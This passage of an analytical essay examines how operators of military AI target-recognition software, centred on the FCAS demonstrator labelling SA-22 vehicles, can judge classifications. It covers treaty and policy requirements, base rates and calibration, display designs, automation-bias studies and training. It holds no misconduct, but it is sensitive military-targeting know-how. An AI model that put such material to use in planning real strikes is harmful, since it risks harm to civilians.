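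Explanations are more useful before deployment. An engineer who learns that a network relies on the field around the trucks knows that testers should film the same trucks on sand. This supports Wood's claim about where explanations belong and partly answers Boothby's question, because looking for wrong reasons is a good way to choose the next test. The test results support a statement only about one version of the software in the conditions tested. Armed forces can reasonably rely on that statement, but they should not shorten it to "97 per cent accurate".

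### What the rules require

The relevant binding rules are in two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Germany, France, Spain and Britain are parties to it. The United States is not, though its own doctrine also requires feasible precautions in attack.

Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before the weapon enters service, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective. Neither article mentions whether the operator must understand the software.

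According to Boothby, the reviewer considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. Commanders may then assume that the systems they receive are lawful within the limits set by the review or the weapon's instructions. A commander who uses software in snow when those documents cover only summer use can no longer make that assumption and needs new legal advice.

Boothby suggests that states may have to set trustworthiness thresholds for different uses of AI. He would expect a high score for anything involving force and perhaps ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Testing alone could never justify a ten, because after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about $3/n$, which never reaches zero.

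Explicit demands for understanding appear mostly in policies. NATO's first AI strategy required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", as Sullivan notes. The revised strategy kept the principle without adding any goals for explainability.

Britain's 2022 policy goes further than the other texts because it alone mentions outputs. It says that "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", as quoted in the training tool *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*. But the policy also acknowledges that some machine learning is difficult to explain fully, and it calls for the ability to audit "either the systems or their outputs" to the satisfaction of those formally responsible. The understanding required depends on the person's role, and it may consist of knowing the system's limits, its proper environment and how it can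 fail. An operator could meet that requirement without being able to explain why the system labelled a particular truck "SA-22".

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that it also keeps an older requirement that commanders and operators use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Wood cites the directive as one of the documents that treat explainability as a relevant factor.

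According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that the update was still pending in late July. The 2023 version still applies unless the Pentagon has since replaced it without attracting notice. Neither version would necessarily cover a program that only labels trucks. CSIS favors treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition.

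The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described in its 2021 position as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military however they are being used, such as tanks and missile launchers. An SA-22 is an obvious example, so much would depend on the type label under such a rule.

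The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft of possible treaty elements, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An earlier version also asked states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The drafters removed this line, and Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asked them to put it back.

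By September, similar language had returned to the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praises the new draft's provisions for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. According to a UN transcript of the session, one delegation welcomed the addition and also wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The chairman later told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

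The provisions are not legally binding, even if the last night of negotiations left them unchanged. According to another UN transcript, Turkey agreed to the report on the understanding that its elements create no new legal obligations.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The ICRC regretted the outcome and reminded states that 163 of them had called for negotiations the month before.

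| Rule | What it requires | System or single output | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, Protocol I | a legal review of new weapons | system | states that are parties |
| Article 57, Protocol I | everything feasible to verify the target | neither, since it concerns the target | states that are parties |
| NATO's AI strategy | "appropriately understandable" AI | system | nobody legally |
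| British policy of 2022 | appropriate understanding by relevant people | both, though auditing either will do | the defence ministry, as policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 | appropriate care and human judgement | system and its use | the Department of Defense |
| ICRC position | a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | the system's effects | nobody |
| UN draft of September 2026 | predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable weapons | system | nobody |

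The ICRC's position and the UN draft probably wouldn't apply to the demonstrator's operator anyway. By the usual definition, which Wood takes from the ICRC and the Pentagon, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. A system that requires an operator to press "Confirm" doesn't meet that definition, even if the operator always presses it.

### Verifying the target without the software

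Article 57 requires people to verify the target. An operator who zooms in on the truck, sees the missile tubes, learns of a matching radar emission and watches the truck move off with an enemy column has done much of this, even if she knows nothing about the network that first flagged it. Similarly, a commander who acts on a tip from a villager doesn't have to understand the villager, provided that he can send someone to look.

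Sullivan's argument is much stronger where looking at a target doesn't help to verify it. One of his examples is Habsora, or "the Gospel", an AI system that Israeli officials credited with raising the number of sites they could target in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. If a program lists an apartment building because of a pattern in many pieces of data, an officer won't find the reason in a picture of the building. The data are the evidence, so nobody can verify the target without seeing them, and it's hard to see how a good test record could make up for that. Recognizing an SA-22 is an easier case, because the vehicle's military character is usually visible.

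The check has to be independent of the software, though. Suppose 5 in every 100 labels are wrong and a second source fails to expose one in ten of those. If the software and the second source fail for unrelated reasons, 0.5 wrong labels per 100 go undetected. If a single cause, such as a tarpaulin, makes both fail in half of the wrong cases, 2.75 per 100 go undetected, more than five times as many.

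A second look at the same blurred picture by someone who has already read the label is at best a partly independent check on the classification. The same is true of a second network trained on the same photographs as the first. A radar emission is a better check, but only if the recognition program hasn't already used it. The operator therefore needs to know what information goes into the software. Sullivan asks for this and for how the software weighed the information, but where an independent check is available, the list of inputs will usually be enough.

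There may be no time for any check, because an SA-22 can launch within seconds and "feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. In the demonstrator's scenario, however, the SA-22 threatens an uncrewed aircraft. Unless crewed aircraft were close behind, an armed force that stood to lose only equipment would find it harder to argue that another minute of checking was not feasible.

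If there really is no time, the label and its test record may be most of what the commander has. No treaty sets an accuracy rate at which that is enough. Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Someone has to decide how much doubt a label leaves about whether a truck's driver is a civilian, and it leaves quite a lot if the system was tested in a different season.

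### Who answers for a wrong label

Hälterlein and Weber argue that operators can't fairly bear full responsibility for outputs they can't understand. Wood would hold handlers responsible for an opaque system's mistakes, as he thinks it reasonable to do with dog handlers. These positions are closer than they seem if the handler has had all the training Wood recommends. But an operator who received a new version of the network this morning has not had that training, and it would be unfair to hold her to the same standard.

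According to Rieks, the operator can be blamed whether she follows the system or overrules it. If she follows a bad recommendation, people will ask whether she was too inexperienced to distrust it. If she overrules a good one, they will ask why she ignored such an expensive system. He wants the software to indicate how certain it is, and armed forces to apply the same culture of error management to its mistakes as they do to people's.

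Koch says that responsibility never lies with the machine, only with the people who use, build and design it. His example is a frigate whose defences against low-flying missiles run fully automatically because there is no time for human control. The commander decides whether to switch them on, and leaves them off when arriving for Kiel Week, a large sailing festival. He can answer for that decision without understanding the code. Other people had already decided how the system should react once it was on.

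The same division of responsibility would work for target labels. An operator who had half a minute and confirmed an SA-22 without looking at the picture is at fault, whatever the network did. If the network had learned to recognise the field rather than the vehicle, she could not have known, and the people who tested it only on that field are more responsible than she is. A commander who used it elsewhere against the instructions is more responsible still.

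Criminal courts are unlikely to close the gap if nobody draws these lines beforehand. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an operator who honestly mistook a timber lorry for an SA-22 did not intend to attack a civilian. If her superiors can say the same, and the manufacturer has overwritten the old version of the network, the driver's family may find that everyone involved acted in good faith and nobody is responsible.

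## What information and training help an operator judge a classification?

An operator who reads "SA22 (83%)" will probably assume that the object has an 83 per cent chance of being an SA-22. She is right only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 83 in 100 objects scored at about 83 per cent are correctly labelled. Testers can check this by running the software on known vehicles, grouping the labels by score and counting how many in each group are correct. If only 60 in 100 are correct at a score of 83 per cent, the software is overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports that neural networks are particularly prone to this. Engineers can adjust the scores to match the test results, but the adjustment holds only for pictures like those in the test.

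Objects of a type that was not in the training data are a harder problem. Many networks turn their raw scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ into percentages with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The softmax formula converts raw scores into percentages by dividing 100 per cent among the types on the software's list. If a truck gets raw scores of 4 for the SA-22, 1 for the Tunguska and 0 for the timber lorry, the SA-22 gets 94 per cent. A combine harvester might fit all three types badly and score 1, −2 and −3, but the SA-22 would still get 94 per cent because the formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. A support vector machine, as in the FCAS demonstrator, has a similar weakness. A strange object can get a high score by lying far out on the SA-22's side of the boundary, even if it is a long way from any vehicle in the training data.

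### Eighteen out of sixty-seven

Even good software can produce mostly false alarms if the vehicle it looks for is rare. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are SA-22s. The software flags 90 per cent of the SA-22s, which is 18, and 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49. The operator gets 67 flagged vehicles, and only 27 per cent of them are SA-22s. If 200 of the 1,000 had been SA-22s, the same software would have flagged 180 of them and 40 other vehicles, and 82 per cent of the flags would have been correct.

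The confidence score has the same problem. Suppose engineers calibrated it on a set of pictures, half of which showed SA-22s. A score of 83 per cent then means that an SA-22 is about five times as likely as another vehicle to get that score. On this road, other vehicles outnumber SA-22s by 49 to 1, so an object with that score has only about a 9 per cent chance of being an SA-22. The software can't correct for this unless somebody gives it an estimate of how common SA-22s are in the area, and an intelligence officer is more likely to have that estimate than an engineer.

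The table shows what moving the threshold would do on this road. The middle row is the case just described, and the last column assumes 30 seconds per check.

| Threshold | SA-22s flagged | SA-22s missed | Other vehicles flagged | Flags that are correct | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% | 59 min |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% | 34 min |
| High | 14 | 6 | 8 | 64% | 11 min |

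The software is equally good at telling SA-22s from other vehicles in all three rows. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence required before saying yes, called the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of real SA-22s flagged, $F$ is the share of other vehicles flagged, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is 2.9 in every row, and the criterion $c$ rises from −0.18 to 0.18 and then to 0.94.

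The best row depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A force with a crewed aircraft close behind the drone has a strong reason to choose the low threshold. But if the operator has only ten minutes, the low threshold means she has to rush through 117 vehicles, which is more dangerous for the lorry drivers. Whoever sets the threshold should at least tell her what it is, because it also affects how far she can trust the absence of a flag.

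The display could give her these numbers in a more useful form. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends translating confidence values into concepts that people already understand. Here, a fair translation would be "About one in four vehicles flagged on this road is an SA-22." It also advises designers to generally avoid showing low-confidence results, which is reasonable for a photo app but could hide an SA-22 from the operator.

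People can also learn to correct for a misleading score. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an AI's answer and its confidence score in 50 trials, asked whether the answer was right, and then immediately told them whether it was. With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55 per cent of the answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87 per cent in the last ten. They accepted 62 per cent of the wrong answers at first and 19 per cent by the end. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of the participants failed to learn the pattern.

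Most participants finished in about nine minutes, so an operator could fit this exercise into her training and repeat it after each network update.

### A part she can look at

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if software reports only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the software also highlights a path, she can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the software used that path to find its answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, though they accept that engineers may need it to find faults.

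Fok and Weld support the claim with a list of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people and software together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the others, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it did equally well with just the recommendation and its confidence score. But Fok and Weld made those judgments themselves, when the results were already known, and none of the five tasks involved classifying pictures.

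By Fok and Weld's standard, the demonstrator's 2021 screen was better than its critics acknowledged. A box marked "Cannon" gives the operator something to look for, and if she finds a cannon, she has learned something about the truck, whether or not the network used the cannon in its classification. A box around the wheels would help her more in ruling out a Tunguska, especially with a small picture of the Tunguska's tracks beside it.

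Finding no wheels in the box would tell her less. A misplaced box shows that the display is wrong, but the truck could still be an SA-22. Similarly, Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that a maze has no exit.

### Several labels, or none

The software could give the operator a short list of possible types, such as "SA-22 or Tunguska", instead of one label. Engineers often make such lists with a method called conformal prediction. They run the network on labelled pictures it was not trained on and choose a cut-off score so that the list includes the true type for, say, 90 per cent of them. For each new picture, the software then lists every type that scores above the cut-off. The list may contain one type when the picture is clear and five when it is blurred.

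The 90 per cent figure holds only if the new pictures resemble the engineers' pictures. It is also an average over all vehicles. For the 1,000 vehicles on the road, the lists could omit the true type for all 20 SA-22s and include it for 900 of the other 980 vehicles, and the average would still be 90 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each type, if they have enough pictures of each.

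Experiments on whether these lists help people have given mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a benefit in a pre-registered experiment. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that on easy pictures people were no more accurate with the lists than with simpler displays, and sometimes less. The lists, especially short ones, had some advantage on pictures unlike the training data. This is encouraging because those pictures worry an operator most, but the participants were labelling images online, not identifying military targets.

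*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. The operator can't learn from "SA-22 or Tunguska" which is more likely, or how likely it is that this particular truck is either. The list is probably most useful as an instruction to check the wheels.

Software can also withhold a classification. The submarine display from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB comes close to this when it shows a warning that the classifier needs the user's help. Such a warning could make people more careful. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis when the displayed confidence was low.

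The simplest version declines to classify a vehicle whenever the top score is low. It would catch blurred trucks but miss the combine harvester that scored 94 per cent, so engineers also need to test whether a picture resembles anything in the training data. The screen must then show "unknown" with its own mark, because if the software leaves the vehicle unmarked, the operator can't distinguish a truck the software ruled out from one it couldn't classify.

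### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", software that helps people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. The operator would select "SA-22" and see the evidence for and against it, then do the same for "Tunguska" or "timber lorry". The software might still rule out unlikely types. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for pictures of skin cancer.

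That tool measures evidence by its "weight", the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\mathrm{WoE}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The ratio is how often the evidence $e$ appears when the hypothesis $h$ is true, divided by how often it appears when $h$ is false. The software flags 90 per cent of SA-22s and 5 per cent of other vehicles, so a flag has a ratio of 18. Suppose signals intelligence picks up a matching radar emission from 80 per cent of SA-22s and 2 per cent of other vehicles, whether or not the software has flagged them. An emission then has a ratio of 40. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 49 by 18 and 40 gives 720 to 49, so a flagged vehicle with a matching emission has a 94 per cent chance of being an SA-22. If signals intelligence picks up no matching emission, the chance is about 7 per cent.

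The operator doesn't need to do this arithmetic, but it shows why a second source can be more useful than a better explanation of the first. One signals intelligence report changes the chance from 27 per cent to either 94 or 7 per cent, and no heatmap of the original picture could be expected to change it that much.

Trials of evaluative displays have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with an evaluative display than with a recommendation. They also relied less on the software, though they ignored good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its display showed evidence only on request, and participants made little use of it.

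Benk and Miller looked at the kinds of mistakes people make as well as the number. They gave 290 members of the public word puzzles in which a proposed theme might or might not be present, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with every display, but the displays changed people's criterion, which is how much evidence they required. Compared with having no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower when the display gave a recommendation and 0.34 lower when it also gave an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. Showing evidence alone hardly changed it.

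A shift of 0.34 is about as large as the move from the middle threshold to the low one in the table of SA-22s, which lowers the criterion by 0.36 and doubles the number of other vehicles flagged. An operator whose own criterion moved that far could confirm twice as many harmless trucks. Knowing more about the task made people better at the puzzles but did not protect them from the shift.

Examining the evidence also takes time. Participants spent 48.5 seconds on a puzzle with the evidence-only display and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The operator still needs some flags, since someone has to choose 67 vehicles from the 1,000. The software could mark those 67 with unlabelled boxes and show the evidence only for the vehicles she finds hard to identify.

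### Judging before seeing the label

Hiding the label until the operator has entered a judgement is another way to protect her own standard of evidence. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 participants, people who attempted a task alone before consulting an AI did better than people who had the AI from the start.

Doctors did not benefit in the same way from judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to get a language model's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it second 82 per cent, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did better by 8.9 per cent. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so the doctors had little to gain by disagreeing with it. Judging first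 should help more when the software is often wrong, as it may be in snow or against new camouflage.

A wrong AI answer can still mislead people who have first made their own judgment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays gave their own answer before seeing the AI's decision and heatmap. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

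People may also dislike the procedure. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that most reduced over-reliance in earlier research were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), three designs of this type failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

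*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the operator's task. In it, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

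In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answers about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether an AI or an analyst, as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made practically no difference to the civilians.

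Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer and seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. The experiment also doesn't show that judging first helps, since all the participants did so.

If the operator's display puts an unlabelled box around every vehicle the software has flagged and no others, the box itself amounts to a label. The designers could also box some unflagged vehicles, so that she can't assume a boxed vehicle was flagged. Checking ten random ones would take her five minutes at 30 seconds each. These ten would rarely include a missed SA-22, because at the middle threshold only 2 of the 933 unflagged vehicles are SA-22s, but they would give her a reason to look properly at each vehicle.

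### What training could teach

In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025), Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, call for AI literacy at all levels. The effect of a short general course on an operator is less clear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the same aircraft task. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after the AI's advice 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

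Horowitz and Kahn counted all changes of answer, including those from wrong to right, and compared different people instead of training anyone, so their findings do not show that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. In the later study, knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian. Something else about the cadets may explain why they differed from the civilians, such as their military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point.

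Lessons about a particular system's failures are more promising, but people have to recognise when a lesson applies. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people the patterns in a language model's mistakes. They became better at predicting its failures in 10 school and university subjects and worse in 4. The paper suggests that people find it hard to match a new case to a description of a failure. An operator who is told that the software is less reliable on partly covered vehicles may not know whether a truck behind a hedge counts. Instructors could show her pairs of similar pictures, one that the software labelled correctly and one that it didn't.

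Training can also help people give more specific descriptions of what they see. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts took a 30-minute course on spotting AI-generated images. The share of their written comments that named a concrete cue rose from 33 to 42 per cent. The comments came from only 24 analysts, and spotting a fake photograph is a different task from judging a targeting classification. But an operator who can name the cue she relied on can give her commander a specific reason for her judgement.

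Practice sessions need to include wrong labels. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists got ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. A demonstration in which the software is always right could have a similar effect on operators.

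None of what an operator most needs to learn requires computer science:

- Work out from counts how many of the flagged vehicles are likely to be real, and redo the sum when SA-22s become rarer.
- Know which types the software can name, and that it may give any other object one of those names.
- Learn the visible parts that separate the SA-22 from the vehicles most like it.
- Practise on the version of the software in service, with wrong labels and missed vehicles included, and get the right answer after each decision.
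- Know which other sources are independent of the picture and how to request them.

Nearly all the evidence for these designs and lessons comes from civilians who had plenty of time. Everett's doctors spent more than ten minutes on each case, and Benk and Miller's participants could take as long as they liked on a puzzle. The cadets had to answer within seconds, but no lives depended on their answers.

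The FCAS demonstrator would be a good place to fill this gap. Koch wants it to let soldiers experience AI-supported targeting, including the stress, as realistically as possible (*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, 2022). Its video is synthetic, so the developers know what every vehicle is. They could randomly assign trained operators to see the label at once, to see it after making their own judgment, or to see only the evidence. They could then count the harmless trucks each group confirms and the SA-22s it misses, with five seconds per vehicle and with thirty.
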